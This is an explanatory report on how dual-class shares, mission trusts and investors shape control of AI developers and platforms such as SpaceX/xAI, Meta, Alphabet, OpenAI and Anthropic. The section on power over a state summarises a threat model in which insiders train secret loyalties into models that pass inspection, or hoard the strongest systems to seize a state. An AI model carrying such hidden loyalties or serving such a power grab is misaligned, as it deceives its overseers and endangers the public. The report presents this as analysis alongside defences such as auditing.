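# How control by a founder or by investors affects the safety and public benefit of AI companies and platforms

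## Who controls the main AI companies and platforms, and by what means?

Corporate control is the power to choose who runs a company and, through them, to decide what it does. At several firms that build advanced AI or run large social platforms, one or two founders hold that power because their shares carry extra votes. Elsewhere, a nonprofit, a trust or a group of investors holds much of it. People disagree about whether these arrangements lead companies to benefit or harm the public, and they tend to conflate three questions: who holds the power, whether the holder used it in a given case, and whether the result was good or bad. Company filings show fairly precisely who holds the power but contain very little on the other two questions.

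### From a share to a decision

A share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's profits and value, and usually a vote at shareholder meetings. The size of that claim is the holder's *economic stake*. A holder has *voting control* when they have more than half of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. If every share carries one vote, someone with a 20% economic stake also has 20% of the votes. At many founder-led technology companies, votes are not proportional to economic stakes.

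Shareholders make few decisions directly. They elect directors, approve certain mergers and changes to the company's charter, and vote on proposals from other shareholders. They do not vote on whether a model is ready for release or how a feed ranks posts. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, who runs the company, and can usually dismiss them. A *controller*, a person or group able to decide most shareholder votes or choose most directors, therefore has power through the board over who runs the company.

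Some controlling shareholders also hold board seats or executive posts. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer of SpaceX, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), published on the eve of the company's stock market listing. Larry Page and Sergey Brin sit on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, but Sundar Pichai is its chief executive. Zuckerberg and Musk can therefore give orders themselves, while Page and Brin, as shareholders, can only replace the people who do.

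A founder can keep control of a company even when most of its directors are independent, which means roughly that they have no job at the company and no significant business tie to it. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent out before its annual meeting, classes eleven of its twelve board nominees as independent, but Zuckerberg has most of the votes in the board election.

Some shareholder votes do not bind the board. In November 2025, shareholders of Tesla, Musk's car company, voted on an advisory proposal that Tesla invest in xAI, Musk's AI company. *Tap dancing through a minefield* (Occhino, 2026) reports about 1.06 billion shares in favour, 916 million against and more than 473 million abstaining. Tesla's bylaws treat an abstention as a vote against, so the proposal failed. Tesla still disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026.

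### How ten votes a share turn a minority into a majority

A company with *dual-class shares* gives some shares more votes than others. The term also covers companies with three classes. In the common American form, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders keep Class B shares with ten. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Alphabet, Meta, Palantir and Berkshire Hathaway among the companies with more than one class.

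The arithmetic is short. Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, every one of them a ten-vote share, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. For each share in existence the founder casts 10x votes and the others cast 1 − x. The total is 1 + 9x, so the founder's part of the vote is

10x / (1 + 9x).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. With 15% of the shares, the founder has about 64% of the votes.

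The *control gap* is the difference between a controller's share of the votes and their economic stake. Under the ten-vote formula, it is widest, at 52 percentage points, when the founder owns about 24% of the shares and casts 76% of the votes. The gap matters because it measures how much of the loss from a bad decision falls on people who could not have stopped it. For example, a founder with 15% of the shares bears 15 cents of each dollar the company loses.

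Two further features help founders keep control. Class B shares generally turn into one-vote shares when the owner sells them, so a founder who keeps theirs gains a larger share of the vote whenever another Class B holder sells. Some companies also issue shares with no vote. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists 5,456 million non-voting Class C shares, 45% of all the company's shares. Alphabet can use these shares to pay staff or buy companies without reducing the founders' share of the vote.

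### The main companies compared

Besides votes, control can come through a *mission body*, a trust or nonprofit that can choose company directors in order to protect a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one. Both are also *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. This legal form does not change who picks the directors.

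| Company | Date of figures | Who can choose most directors | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owns xAI and X) | June 2026 | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 46% of shares, or 40% without unvested shares |
| Meta | April 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | April 2026 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | 27.4% and 25.3%, together 52.7% | Brin about 6%; Page at least 3.2% |
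| OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Special right to appoint directors | Foundation about 26%; Microsoft about 27% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Special class of shares that elects directors | Trust: none |
| Mistral (France) | September 2025 | Unclear | Not published | ASML, a chip-equipment maker, about 11% |
| DeepSeek (China) | May 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Majority | About 84% |

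The first three rows are based on securities filings, and the other four on less reliable sources. OpenAI and ASML announced the percentages given for them, but new funding rounds may have reduced those stakes since. The DeepSeek figure comes from press accounts of Chinese company records.

Meta's row can easily be checked against its *Form 10-Q* (2026), which lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in late April. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which make up about 13.5% of all shares and, by the formula, carry 61% of the votes. Shareholders campaigning for more disclosure give the same two percentages in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. They want Meta to publish vote results separately for each class because a controller's votes hide other shareholders' views.

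At Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, a proposal on the dual-class structure got 26.5% support, according to *Meta AGM Results* in the shareholder newsletter corpgov, which also puts Zuckerberg's holding at 3.42 billion votes. If every share was voted, about 1.5 billion votes were in favour, out of some 2.2 billion that Zuckerberg did not hold. Assuming he voted against, at least two thirds of the other votes cast backed the proposal, since lower turnout would make that share larger.

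The ownership table in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) gives Page 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, for a total of 52.7%. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, wrongly puts their combined share at 90%, probably by confusing votes with *Class B shares*, of which the two founders own about 89%. Neither founder has voting control alone, and together they exceed half the votes by less than three percentage points. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

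Their economic stakes are harder to determine because the proxy table omits the non-voting Class C shares. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), an insider filing from February, lists about 360 million Class C shares for Brin. Together with his Class B shares, these amount to roughly 6% of the company. Page's Class B shares amount to 3.2%, and any Class C shares he holds would add to that.

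### SpaceX

SpaceX counts as an AI company because of two mergers. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acquired the social platform X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI became SpaceXAI in July, and Musk has announced that it will be renamed SpaceXSI but has not said when (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). Musk controlled all three companies before they combined. The mergers moved X and Grok into a company with public shareholders but did not reduce his control of either.

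SpaceX listed its shares on June 12, 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, Musk would have 82.4% of the votes immediately afterwards, or 84.4% counting 350 million shares he had options to buy.

Musk holds about 46% of SpaceX's shares, but 1.3 billion of those have not vested, meaning Musk does not fully own them yet. Without them, Musk's economic stake is about 40%. A billion of the unvested shares vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on further market values and on data centres beyond Earth. Musk can already vote all the unvested shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes, but would have 78% of the votes without them.

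The control gap at SpaceX, around 36 to 42 percentage points, is somewhat narrower than the 47 points at Meta. Musk bears a far larger share of the cost of a mistake than Zuckerberg does. The rules around voting set SpaceX apart.

Holders of Class B shares, voting on their own, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. They keep that right as long as any Class B share exists, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The charter also requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive. He holds more than 90% of the Class B shares, so he can't be removed without his consent. At most dual-class companies, the board keeps the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, as the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points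 out, even if the founder could then vote out the directors who did it. SpaceX's directors lack that authority, which gives a board a way to act in an emergency and force the founder to respond in public.

SpaceX also uses Nasdaq's exemptions for a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. It need not have a majority of independent directors, and it does not expect its pay and nominating committees to be fully independent. Three public pension investors (CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State) wrote in May, in a letter that Occhino quotes, that this would be "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter of June 9, three days before the listing (CII, 2026).

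### Suing a controller

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller can sometimes sue. Their main tool is the derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings a claim on the company's behalf, typically against its directors or officers. Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, sets no minimum holding for such a suit. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require plaintiffs to hold a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3% of its shares. SpaceX chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Among the people in the company's ownership table, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director whose investment firm holds a large block, exceeded that threshold.

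A shareholder who got past the threshold would meet further obstacles:

- The case must go to the Texas Business Court. If another court finally refuses to send it there, it goes to private arbitration.
- Shareholders give up jury trials, and they cannot join together in a class action unless the company agrees.
- Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on proper information. The plaintiff must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

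Courts may strike down parts of this arrangement. SpaceX warned investors that courts have not tested its position on federal securities claims, but a federal district court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

SpaceX's rules for shareholder proposals are even tighter. A proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him. Meta's shareholders put ten proposals on the ballot in May 2026. All of them lost, but the votes left a public record of what outside investors thought. SpaceX may never have such a record.

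Delaware also moved in this direction in 2025, rewriting its law after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to take companies elsewhere. Renta argues that the change makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny of deals in which they have a personal interest. Renta is a campaigner whose article also contains the mistaken Alphabet figure, but its description of the Texas threshold matches what SpaceX disclosed. Making derivative suits harder to bring is a real but limited loss for AI safety, because these suits address damage to the company and so cover an unsafe product only if it also cost shareholders money.

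### The proposed merger with Tesla

These rules would apply to a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, since Musk leads both companies. On October 20, 2026, Musk called a merger "a good idea" and said that both boards had formed special committees at shareholders' request (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). He said that a "conflicted party" could not take part in the talks and that calling the deal certain would be an overstatement. Tesla described its committee's task more loosely, as exploring a deeper relationship with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

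By early November, Tesla and SpaceX had disclosed no terms for their proposed merger in their quarterly filings, and SpaceX's committee had not reached a decision, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Scott's *Independent Committees Hold The Key* (2026) reported that the proposal was still with the two companies' committees on November 30.

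Tesla has one class of shares, and Musk holds well under half of them. If SpaceX paid for Tesla with its own one-vote shares, which is only one possible structure, Tesla's shareholders would lose their ability to outvote Musk. The new shares would barely threaten his majority at SpaceX, because the company would have to issue about 42 billion of them to other people before he fell to half the votes. That is more than three times all the shares it had at listing. The committees are therefore the main check on the terms. Texas law allows a company to ask a court at the outset to rule that the members of such a committee are independent, and anyone who wants to challenge their independence afterwards needs new facts.

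### Power without votes

People with few votes or none can still bend a company's decisions if it needs something from them.

The plainest means of control is money, because lenders and investors can attach conditions before they hand it over. SpaceX's credit agreements restrict its freedom to pay dividends, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, reserved the right in 2025 to cut its planned investment in OpenAI if OpenAI did not restructure. The power of such conditions depends on how badly the company needs the money and who else is offering it. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, and the company was looking to raise about $74 billion from its listing. In theory this gave the buyers considerable leverage, but they did not use it to win ordinary voting rights. Many investors no longer think voting rights are worth much, an economist told Reuters, and a large pension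 fund that objects has little leverage when others are happy to take its place.

Suppliers of computing capacity can also influence a developer through price, timing and the amount they agree to provide, because training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing capacity and own part of it. xAI is less exposed because it runs its own data centres, which had about one gigawatt of capacity in March 2026. It still buys its processors from other companies, and SpaceX is planning a chip factory with Tesla and Intel partly to guard against shortages. If the factory succeeds, xAI will depend less on outside chip suppliers, which are among the few outsiders able to slow it down.

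Employees also have power over AI companies, because they can threaten to leave. SpaceX tells investors that it depends on engineers whom rivals also want, and every leading AI developer is in the same position. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days even though the board had the formal power to dismiss him. Employees can use the same threat against a founder or to defend one, and whether it makes a company safer depends on what they want.

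## Why might an owner's control make a company safer or more harmful?

Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI company $1 billion, perhaps because it delays a model by several months while staff test it for dangerous abilities. A founder with a 15% economic stake who orders the delay loses $150 million, and the other shareholders lose $850 million whether they agree or not. If the same founder has the company's chatbot favour a political ally, and the company loses $1 billion as customers leave, the founder also loses $150 million, so the share structure doesn't make the safety measure any cheaper for the founder than the political favour.

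Voting control also removes the threat of dismissal. A hired chief executive with 0.1% of the shares would lose just $1 million from either decision, but shareholders could elect directors who would dismiss that executive. A controller's financial loss still depends on the size of their stake. If a decision reduced their company's value by $1 billion, Musk would lose about $400 million, Zuckerberg about $135 million and Brin about $60 million.

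Control therefore increases the effect of the controller's aims, good or bad. Most of the dispute over founder control is about whether founders have better aims and judgement than whoever would decide in their place.

### Freedom to give up profit

A founder who cares about safety can pay for it without winning a vote. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, supply the economics of such a choice, though their examples are pollution and guns rather than AI. A company can run cleanly and earn $100, or run dirtily, earn $150 and do $60 of damage to other people. Society is $10 better off if it runs cleanly. Let λ be the weight an investor gives to harm done to others, from 0 for indifference to 1 for caring about it as much as about profit. The investor votes for the clean option if

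100 > 150 − 60λ,

which requires λ to be above 5/6. The size of the investor's holding makes no difference, because Hart and Zingales assume that each shareholder feels responsible only for a matching portion of the harm.

A controller decides alone and might feel responsible for all of the harm. With a 15% stake, the clean option costs the controller 15% of $50, or $7.50. The controller therefore chooses it if 60λ is more than 7.5, or λ is above 1/8. In this extension of the model, a mildly conscientious founder would make a sacrifice that only very conscientious shareholders would approve. However, the claim that real controllers feel this way is a guess, and the model leaves out founders who want something harmful.

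Hart and Zingales also describe a process they call *amoral drift*, in which a company without a controller might stop being clean even if most of its shareholders want it to stay clean. In their example, the company is worth $100 if clean and $150 if dirty. A bidder who cares only about money could offer $120 and announce a plan to force holdouts to sell at $110. Each small shareholder reasons that their own decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so they may as well take the $120. The bid succeeds, and the bidder makes the company dirty and gains $30. Nobody has a financial reason to do the reverse, because they would pay $150 for a dirty company that would be worth only $100 once clean.

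A founder with voting control can block such a bid. Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares, like those at Google and Facebook, among the ways to keep a company clean, though they add that these companies have their own governance problems.

The takeover threat is much weaker than it was. Hart and Zingales concede that Delaware courts have made bids with two prices very difficult, and that poison-pill defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift towards profit persists because directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price, but a company can correct that mistake without giving a founder control. Voting control also lets a founder choose the dirty option when other shareholders would vote for the clean one.

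### A plan that outsiders cannot judge

Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), give a reason for control that applies even if the founder isn't generous. A founder may have a plan that will earn unusually high returns but be unable to prove it, because the evidence is secret or is little more than experience and conviction. If the plan, which takes years, has a setback, investors can't tell whether the cause is bad luck or incompetence and may stop it too early, whereas a founder with control can continue.

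Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down when he kept perfecting the design instead of selling cars. Investors replaced him at his second. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great successes of American business. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also succeeded with the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story does not show that entrepreneurs are always right.

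The argument could apply to safety. A developer might spend heavily on research that pays off only if customers later insist on models they can trust, and investors may not be able to tell whether the spending is farsighted or wasteful. But Goshen and Hamdani's own account includes two limits that matter here.

They define the founder's vision as a business plan whose gains go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, and exclude fame and political power. Their theory therefore doesn't cover a safety measure that will never pay for itself. They also accept that dual-class shares leave investors highly exposed to a founder's self-interest or poor management. They prefer that the controller hold a majority of both the shares and the votes. Musk's stake in SpaceX comes fairly close to that, but Zuckerberg owns only 13.5% of Meta.

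Some founders have given similar reasons for keeping control. Goshen and Hamdani cite a 2012 letter in which Google's founders said they had insisted on dual-class shares so they could pursue long-term projects without the risk of losing control. OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit partly because they wanted to direct AI development without any duty to maximise profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

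Musk has asked for more power at Tesla, where he lacks a majority. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) quotes his explanation: "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". He blamed the firms that advise shareholders how to vote, saying they had no clue. His reason assumes that the robots would be safer under him than under whoever shareholders chose instead, and his critics dispute that assumption.

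Founders have an interest in describing their control as good for everyone, so these statements are weak evidence of motive. They are more useful as promises that outsiders can check. For example, Google's founders said they wanted control for the sake of long-term projects, so outsiders can check whether the company continued such projects when those projects lost money.

### Power that outlasts the stake

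The best-known argument against lasting founder control comes from *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel. They pointed out that a controller can sell shares for years and keep the deciding vote. As the controller's stake shrinks, they bear less of the cost of a decision that benefits them privately, such as a favourable deal with another company they own, but they still receive all of the private benefit.

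The effect grows quickly as the stake falls. If a controller with a fraction α of the shares gains a personal benefit B from a decision that costs the company L, the decision is worthwhile for them whenever B is greater than αL. They will accept any loss up to B/α. For a personal benefit worth $100 million:

| Controller's economic stake | Largest company loss the controller would accept |
|---|---|
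| 40% | $250 million |
| 15% | $667 million |
| 9.1%, the least that gives a majority with ten-vote shares | $1.1 billion |

Bebchuk and Kastiel add in *Controllers Unbound* (2026) that American law now restrains controllers less, partly because of Delaware's 2025 changes. They expect controllers to gain in six ways and public investors to lose more than controllers gain.

This argument is about harm to investors rather than to the public. If a controller makes the company overpay for another business they own, shareholders lose money, but no one else is necessarily worse off. The argument applies to safety when a controller's pursuit of personal benefits, such as political influence or the glory of releasing a model first, harms outsiders. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes founders who may put the company at excessive risk by pursuing a costly, fanciful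 vision because it increases their personal impact.

One defense of an owner's control is that investors knew the terms when they bought. Shortly before SpaceX's listing, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) observed that many investors admire Musk's talents so much that they might welcome his freedom from constraints. This defense may answer a disappointed shareholder, but it doesn't apply to people who never bought shares, because they never agreed to the terms.

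A founder with a large fortune in one company also has good reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it. Goshen and Hamdani stress that controllers, unlike most investors, have much of their wealth tied up in a single business. But the founder cannot lose more than the stake is worth, so the incentive does not extend to harm beyond the company's value.

Decision-makers can also cause harm through honest mistakes. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), distinguishes conflict problems, where they put something else ahead of safety, from competence problems, where they fail to spot a danger or deal with it well. A founder who understands the technology may be more competent than an outside director, which counts in favour of founder control. But Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects the visionaries who are right "will protect the wrong ones as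 well". For example, SpaceX's board cannot replace a chief executive who is wrong, though boards usually can.

In theory, separating votes from economic stakes can make a controller easier rather than harder to replace, as Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner showed in 2015. If votes and stakes go together, a better manager who wants control must buy a large block of shares from someone who knows more about their value, and the two may not agree on a price. With dual-class shares, the manager can gain control by buying fewer shares. Adams and Ferreira, who review this argument in detail, found no sign that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer.

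The argument that a controller will sell to someone who would run the company better works best when the controller mainly wants money. Someone who values power for its own sake may not sell at any reasonable price. "Better" here also means making the company more valuable, which a buyer could do by cutting safety. Selling a company also takes months, which is too slow to stop a dangerous release.

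### Power over a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that control of very capable AI could let one person or a small group seize a state. This is much worse than a badly run company, the worst outcome considered in most arguments about corporate control. Leaders who want to take power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove the need for their cooperation.

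The paper describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. People running an AI company could train *secret loyalties* into its models, so that the models pass inspection, enter military or government use and later act for those people. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than anyone opposing them.

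Voting control matters most for the second and third routes. A controller who also runs the company can choose who has access to its best models and remove managers who object. Staff could still threaten to leave, which was enough to bring Altman back to OpenAI, but that threat weakens as AI takes over more of their work. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) also argues that AI is too important to leave to a few "founder kings". Open MIC, which campaigns among investors, proposes giving shareholders more power.

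Ordinary shareholders probably wouldn't be much protection. They vote about once a year and know little about how a company trains its models. A chief executive who owned no shares could still plant a secret loyalty in a model if colleagues helped or failed to notice. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend measures aimed at the systems themselves, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the strongest ones. Founder control makes the danger worse mainly by removing the board's power to dismiss the person responsible.

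Governments can abuse AI too, and a company whose leaders are hard to replace may be better able to resist a government that tries. But a company can resist without founder control: Anthropic, which has no controlling founder, refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. The use of AI to seize a state is still a forecast, and how much weight it deserves depends largely on how soon AI systems can replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires.

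### Would investors choose better?

Hart and Zingales think shareholders would often give up some profit to avoid harm, if companies asked them. Shareholders are ordinary people who own shares directly or through their pension funds. Many pay more for electric cars or free-range chicken, and they have no reason to stop caring about such things when they own shares. Friedman argued that companies should make money and let people spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that some damage is much easier to prevent than to undo. A shareholder who fears mass shootings benefits more if a shop never sells high-capacity magazines than if it sells them and pays a dividend that the shareholder can spend on gun control. The same point applies to releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

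Hart and Zingales therefore recommend putting major policies to a shareholder vote. In a takeover, each shareholder can ignore the harm because one decision to sell will not change the result. In a vote, they assume, people act as if their own vote will decide the matter, so conscience affects their choice. The less harmful option wins if the median shareholder cares enough about the harm. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they say that shareholders do sometimes press for actions that may lower a company's market value. Where a founder has voting control, the other shareholders can express their views in such a vote but cannot decide the outcome.

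Competition affects both whether owners choose a cleaner option and whether that choice reduces harm. If rivals have already driven prices down, the clean option may reduce profit very little, and shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model become more willing to choose it. But if there are only two companies, the clean one may lose its customers to a dirtier rival, and total harm may rise. An AI developer faces the same dilemma when it considers holding back a model that a less careful competitor would release anyway. Hart and Zingales don't resolve this dilemma, which is as hard for a founder as for shareholders.

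Many investors also own small stakes in almost every listed company, which gives them a purely financial reason to care about the harm one company does to others. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a test, at an expected cost of $5 billion to other listed companies through cyberattacks. A fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $10 million from the AI company and lose $50 million on the others. A founder with 15% of the AI company and no other investments would gain $150 million. Hart and Zingales mention this argument only briefly, and they warn that common owners may also discourage companies from competing, which raises prices. The fund's financial reason to prevent harm also extends only to harm that reduces share values, which excludes injury to people who own nothing and the loss of political freedom.

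Other investors have reasons to want more risk. Venture capital funds rely on one or two very large successes to pay for many failures, and hedge fund managers receive a share of the gains they make for clients. Investor control can therefore mean control by a pension fund that would lose money if a cyberattack damaged the wider economy, or by a venture fund that needs the company's next model to be a huge success.

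*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people when they limited the power of ordinary shareholders in order to protect a public mission. Young companies are short of cash, so they pay scarce engineers in shares, and large technology companies want a stake in return for money and computing capacity. The chapter calls these groups *superstakeholders*. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and the company can't operate without them.

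The main evidence is Altman's return in 2023. Employees had a great deal of money at stake. A share sale that closed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter describes its explanation as speculative. Staff may have threatened to resign out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had behaved badly, and the threat itself doesn't show which motive they had. The chapter's point about suppliers holds without this example.

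Weiss similarly argues that members of mission bodies may have the right aims and formal control but lack the knowledge or leverage to use that control. Even well-meaning members may give way if the alternative is letting the company fail. Fried and Reiter are harsher, arguing in an abstract published by LexBlog that investors have faced such self-appointed guardians only once before, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, but the case is a reminder that a mission body's good intentions, like a founder's, do not guarantee good results.

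### What outsiders should see if each argument is right

Some of these arguments could each be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times, but they lead to different predictions.

| Argument | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Founders can give up profit for safety | Costly delays or cancelled products that other shareholders complain about |
| Founders need time to pursue their plans | Steady spending on safety through bad years, before customers ask for it |
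| Power outlasts the stake | More deals that favour the founder personally as the founder sells shares |
| Nobody can correct a founder's errors | Repeated failures of the same kind, with changes only after pressure from courts, regulators or customers |
| Founders use companies for personal or political ends | Products that shift towards the owner's stated opinions, even when this loses money |
| Control of AI could help someone seize a state | A few insiders with sole access to the best models, and resistance to outside audits |
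| Shareholders care about more than money | Majorities of outside shareholders voting for safety measures that would cost them money |
| Staff and suppliers cause amoral drift | Weaker safety commitments around funding rounds, employee share sales and computing deals |
| Diversified investors want less harm | Broad index funds pressing all AI companies for safety, and doing so more than single-company investors |

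Several of these signs are ambiguous. A cancelled product may have been unprofitable anyway, and a company may restrict a powerful model to a few people because it is dangerous.

### Wider differences rather than a better average

When thousands of shareholders vote, extreme views tend to cancel out and the result tends to be moderate. When a founder has voting control, the company follows that one person's views, even if they are unusual. If founders and shareholders hold the same range of opinions about safety, more founder-controlled companies should be very careful or very reckless, but their average level of caution should be about the same as that of other companies.

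Founder-controlled companies would be safer or more harmful on average only if founders as a group cared more or less about public harm than the people who would otherwise decide. Either is plausible. Some people start AI companies because they worry about the technology, but people who insist that nobody may ever dismiss them may be unusually sure of their own judgement. Theory does not show which kind is more common, so it gives a clearer reason to expect founder-controlled companies to vary widely than to expect founder control to be good or bad overall.

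The prediction has limits. Companies without a controller also differ from one another because their chief executives differ, especially if shareholders don't monitor them closely. Regulation and competition push all companies towards similar behaviour, and a founder who depends on others for money or chips has less freedom to run the company unusually.

The effect of an owner's control is hard to test among AI companies because so few have a controlling founder. With three or four cases, one very careful or very careless owner would change both the average and the spread. Following a single company over time may be more informative. If the owner directs the company's decisions, its behaviour should change when the owner's views change or when someone else takes control, and should change more than that of rivals facing the same market and laws.

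## What do studies of other companies and of news media show?

Older industries, unlike AI, have thousands of companies with controlling owners. Most research on founder control uses share prices, which measure how well shareholders did. Fewer studies measure harm to other people, such as pollution or deaths, or what news outlets tell their audiences. The most convincing of these compare organisations before and after a change of owner.

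### Why a purchase is a better test than a comparison

Suppose 17% of patients die soon after entering investor-owned nursing homes, and 15% in other homes. The investors may have made care worse, or they may have bought homes in poorer towns where patients were already sicker. Comparing the death rates can't separate these explanations. Statistical adjustment helps, but only with differences that researchers have measured.

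A purchase lets researchers compare a home with its own past, so anything permanent about its building or location drops out. Death rates might have risen that year anyway, so researchers also subtract the change at similar homes that kept their owners:

effect of the purchase = (after − before, at purchased homes) − (after − before, at other homes).

If the death rate rises from 15% to 17% at the purchased homes and from 15% to 16% at the others, the estimated effect is one percentage point. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the death rates of the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the purchase. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the rates changed by similar amounts before the purchase.

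The method still does not isolate the effect of the new owner's wishes. Buyers choose their targets, perhaps because they expect change there. A purchase also often brings new debt, new managers and a merger with the buyer's other businesses, and the estimate includes the effects of all of these.

Founder control rarely ends, so researchers have few chances to compare the same company with and without it. *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 0.5% to 0.9% of family-controlled companies lose their controlling family in a given year. Studies of founders and families therefore mostly compare different companies, and their results are less secure than the best results on investors and media groups.

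### Founders' votes and the value of their companies

It is becoming more common for founders to keep extra votes. Adams and Ferreira examined 3,290 companies that listed their shares in the US between 2000 and 2025. About 10% of new listings had dual-class shares in 2000 and about 35% in 2025, and the recent ones are largely founder-led, venture-backed technology companies. Their sample comes from a list kept by the economist Jay Ritter, with some unusual structures removed. On the fuller list, in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), 37 of the 90 listings in 2025, or 41%, were dual-class.

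The trend doesn't show that the structure works well. Adams and Ferreira review research that found founders keep more control when private funding is plentiful, probably because they can threaten not to list their companies on a stock exchange.

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) tried to separate the effect of insiders' votes from the effect of their economic stake by studying dual-class companies. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic stake between 1995 and 2002. The study found that a company's value rises with the insiders' economic stake and falls with their votes, as Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about insiders who keep control after their stake shrinks predicts.

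But companies that choose dual-class shares may be worth less for other reasons. Gompers and colleagues therefore used *instruments*, characteristics that make dual-class shares more likely but have no other connection with a company's value. One was whether the company was named after a person. The estimates stayed similar but became much less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this instrument is valid, because a founder or family is often still involved in such companies, which could affect their value directly.

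The effect may also change as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compares dual-class companies that listed in the US between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. At the end of the listing year, the ratio of market value to the value of the company's assets was 14% higher at the dual-class companies, but after seven to nine years it was lower than at their matches. The early premium came mainly from companies with relatively young founders in top jobs.

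Over the first eight years, insiders' average economic stake fell from 44% to 34%, while the control gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount occurred mainly in companies whose gap had widened. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies gave up the structure within ten years.

These results fit both Goshen and Hamdani's case for protecting a founder's plan and Bebchuk and Kastiel's case against protecting it forever. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that the results also fit an explanation in which the voting structure causes neither the premium nor its disappearance. Investors may get excited about a company, pay a high price for its shares and accept whatever voting terms the founder wants. The premium then disappears when the excitement fades.

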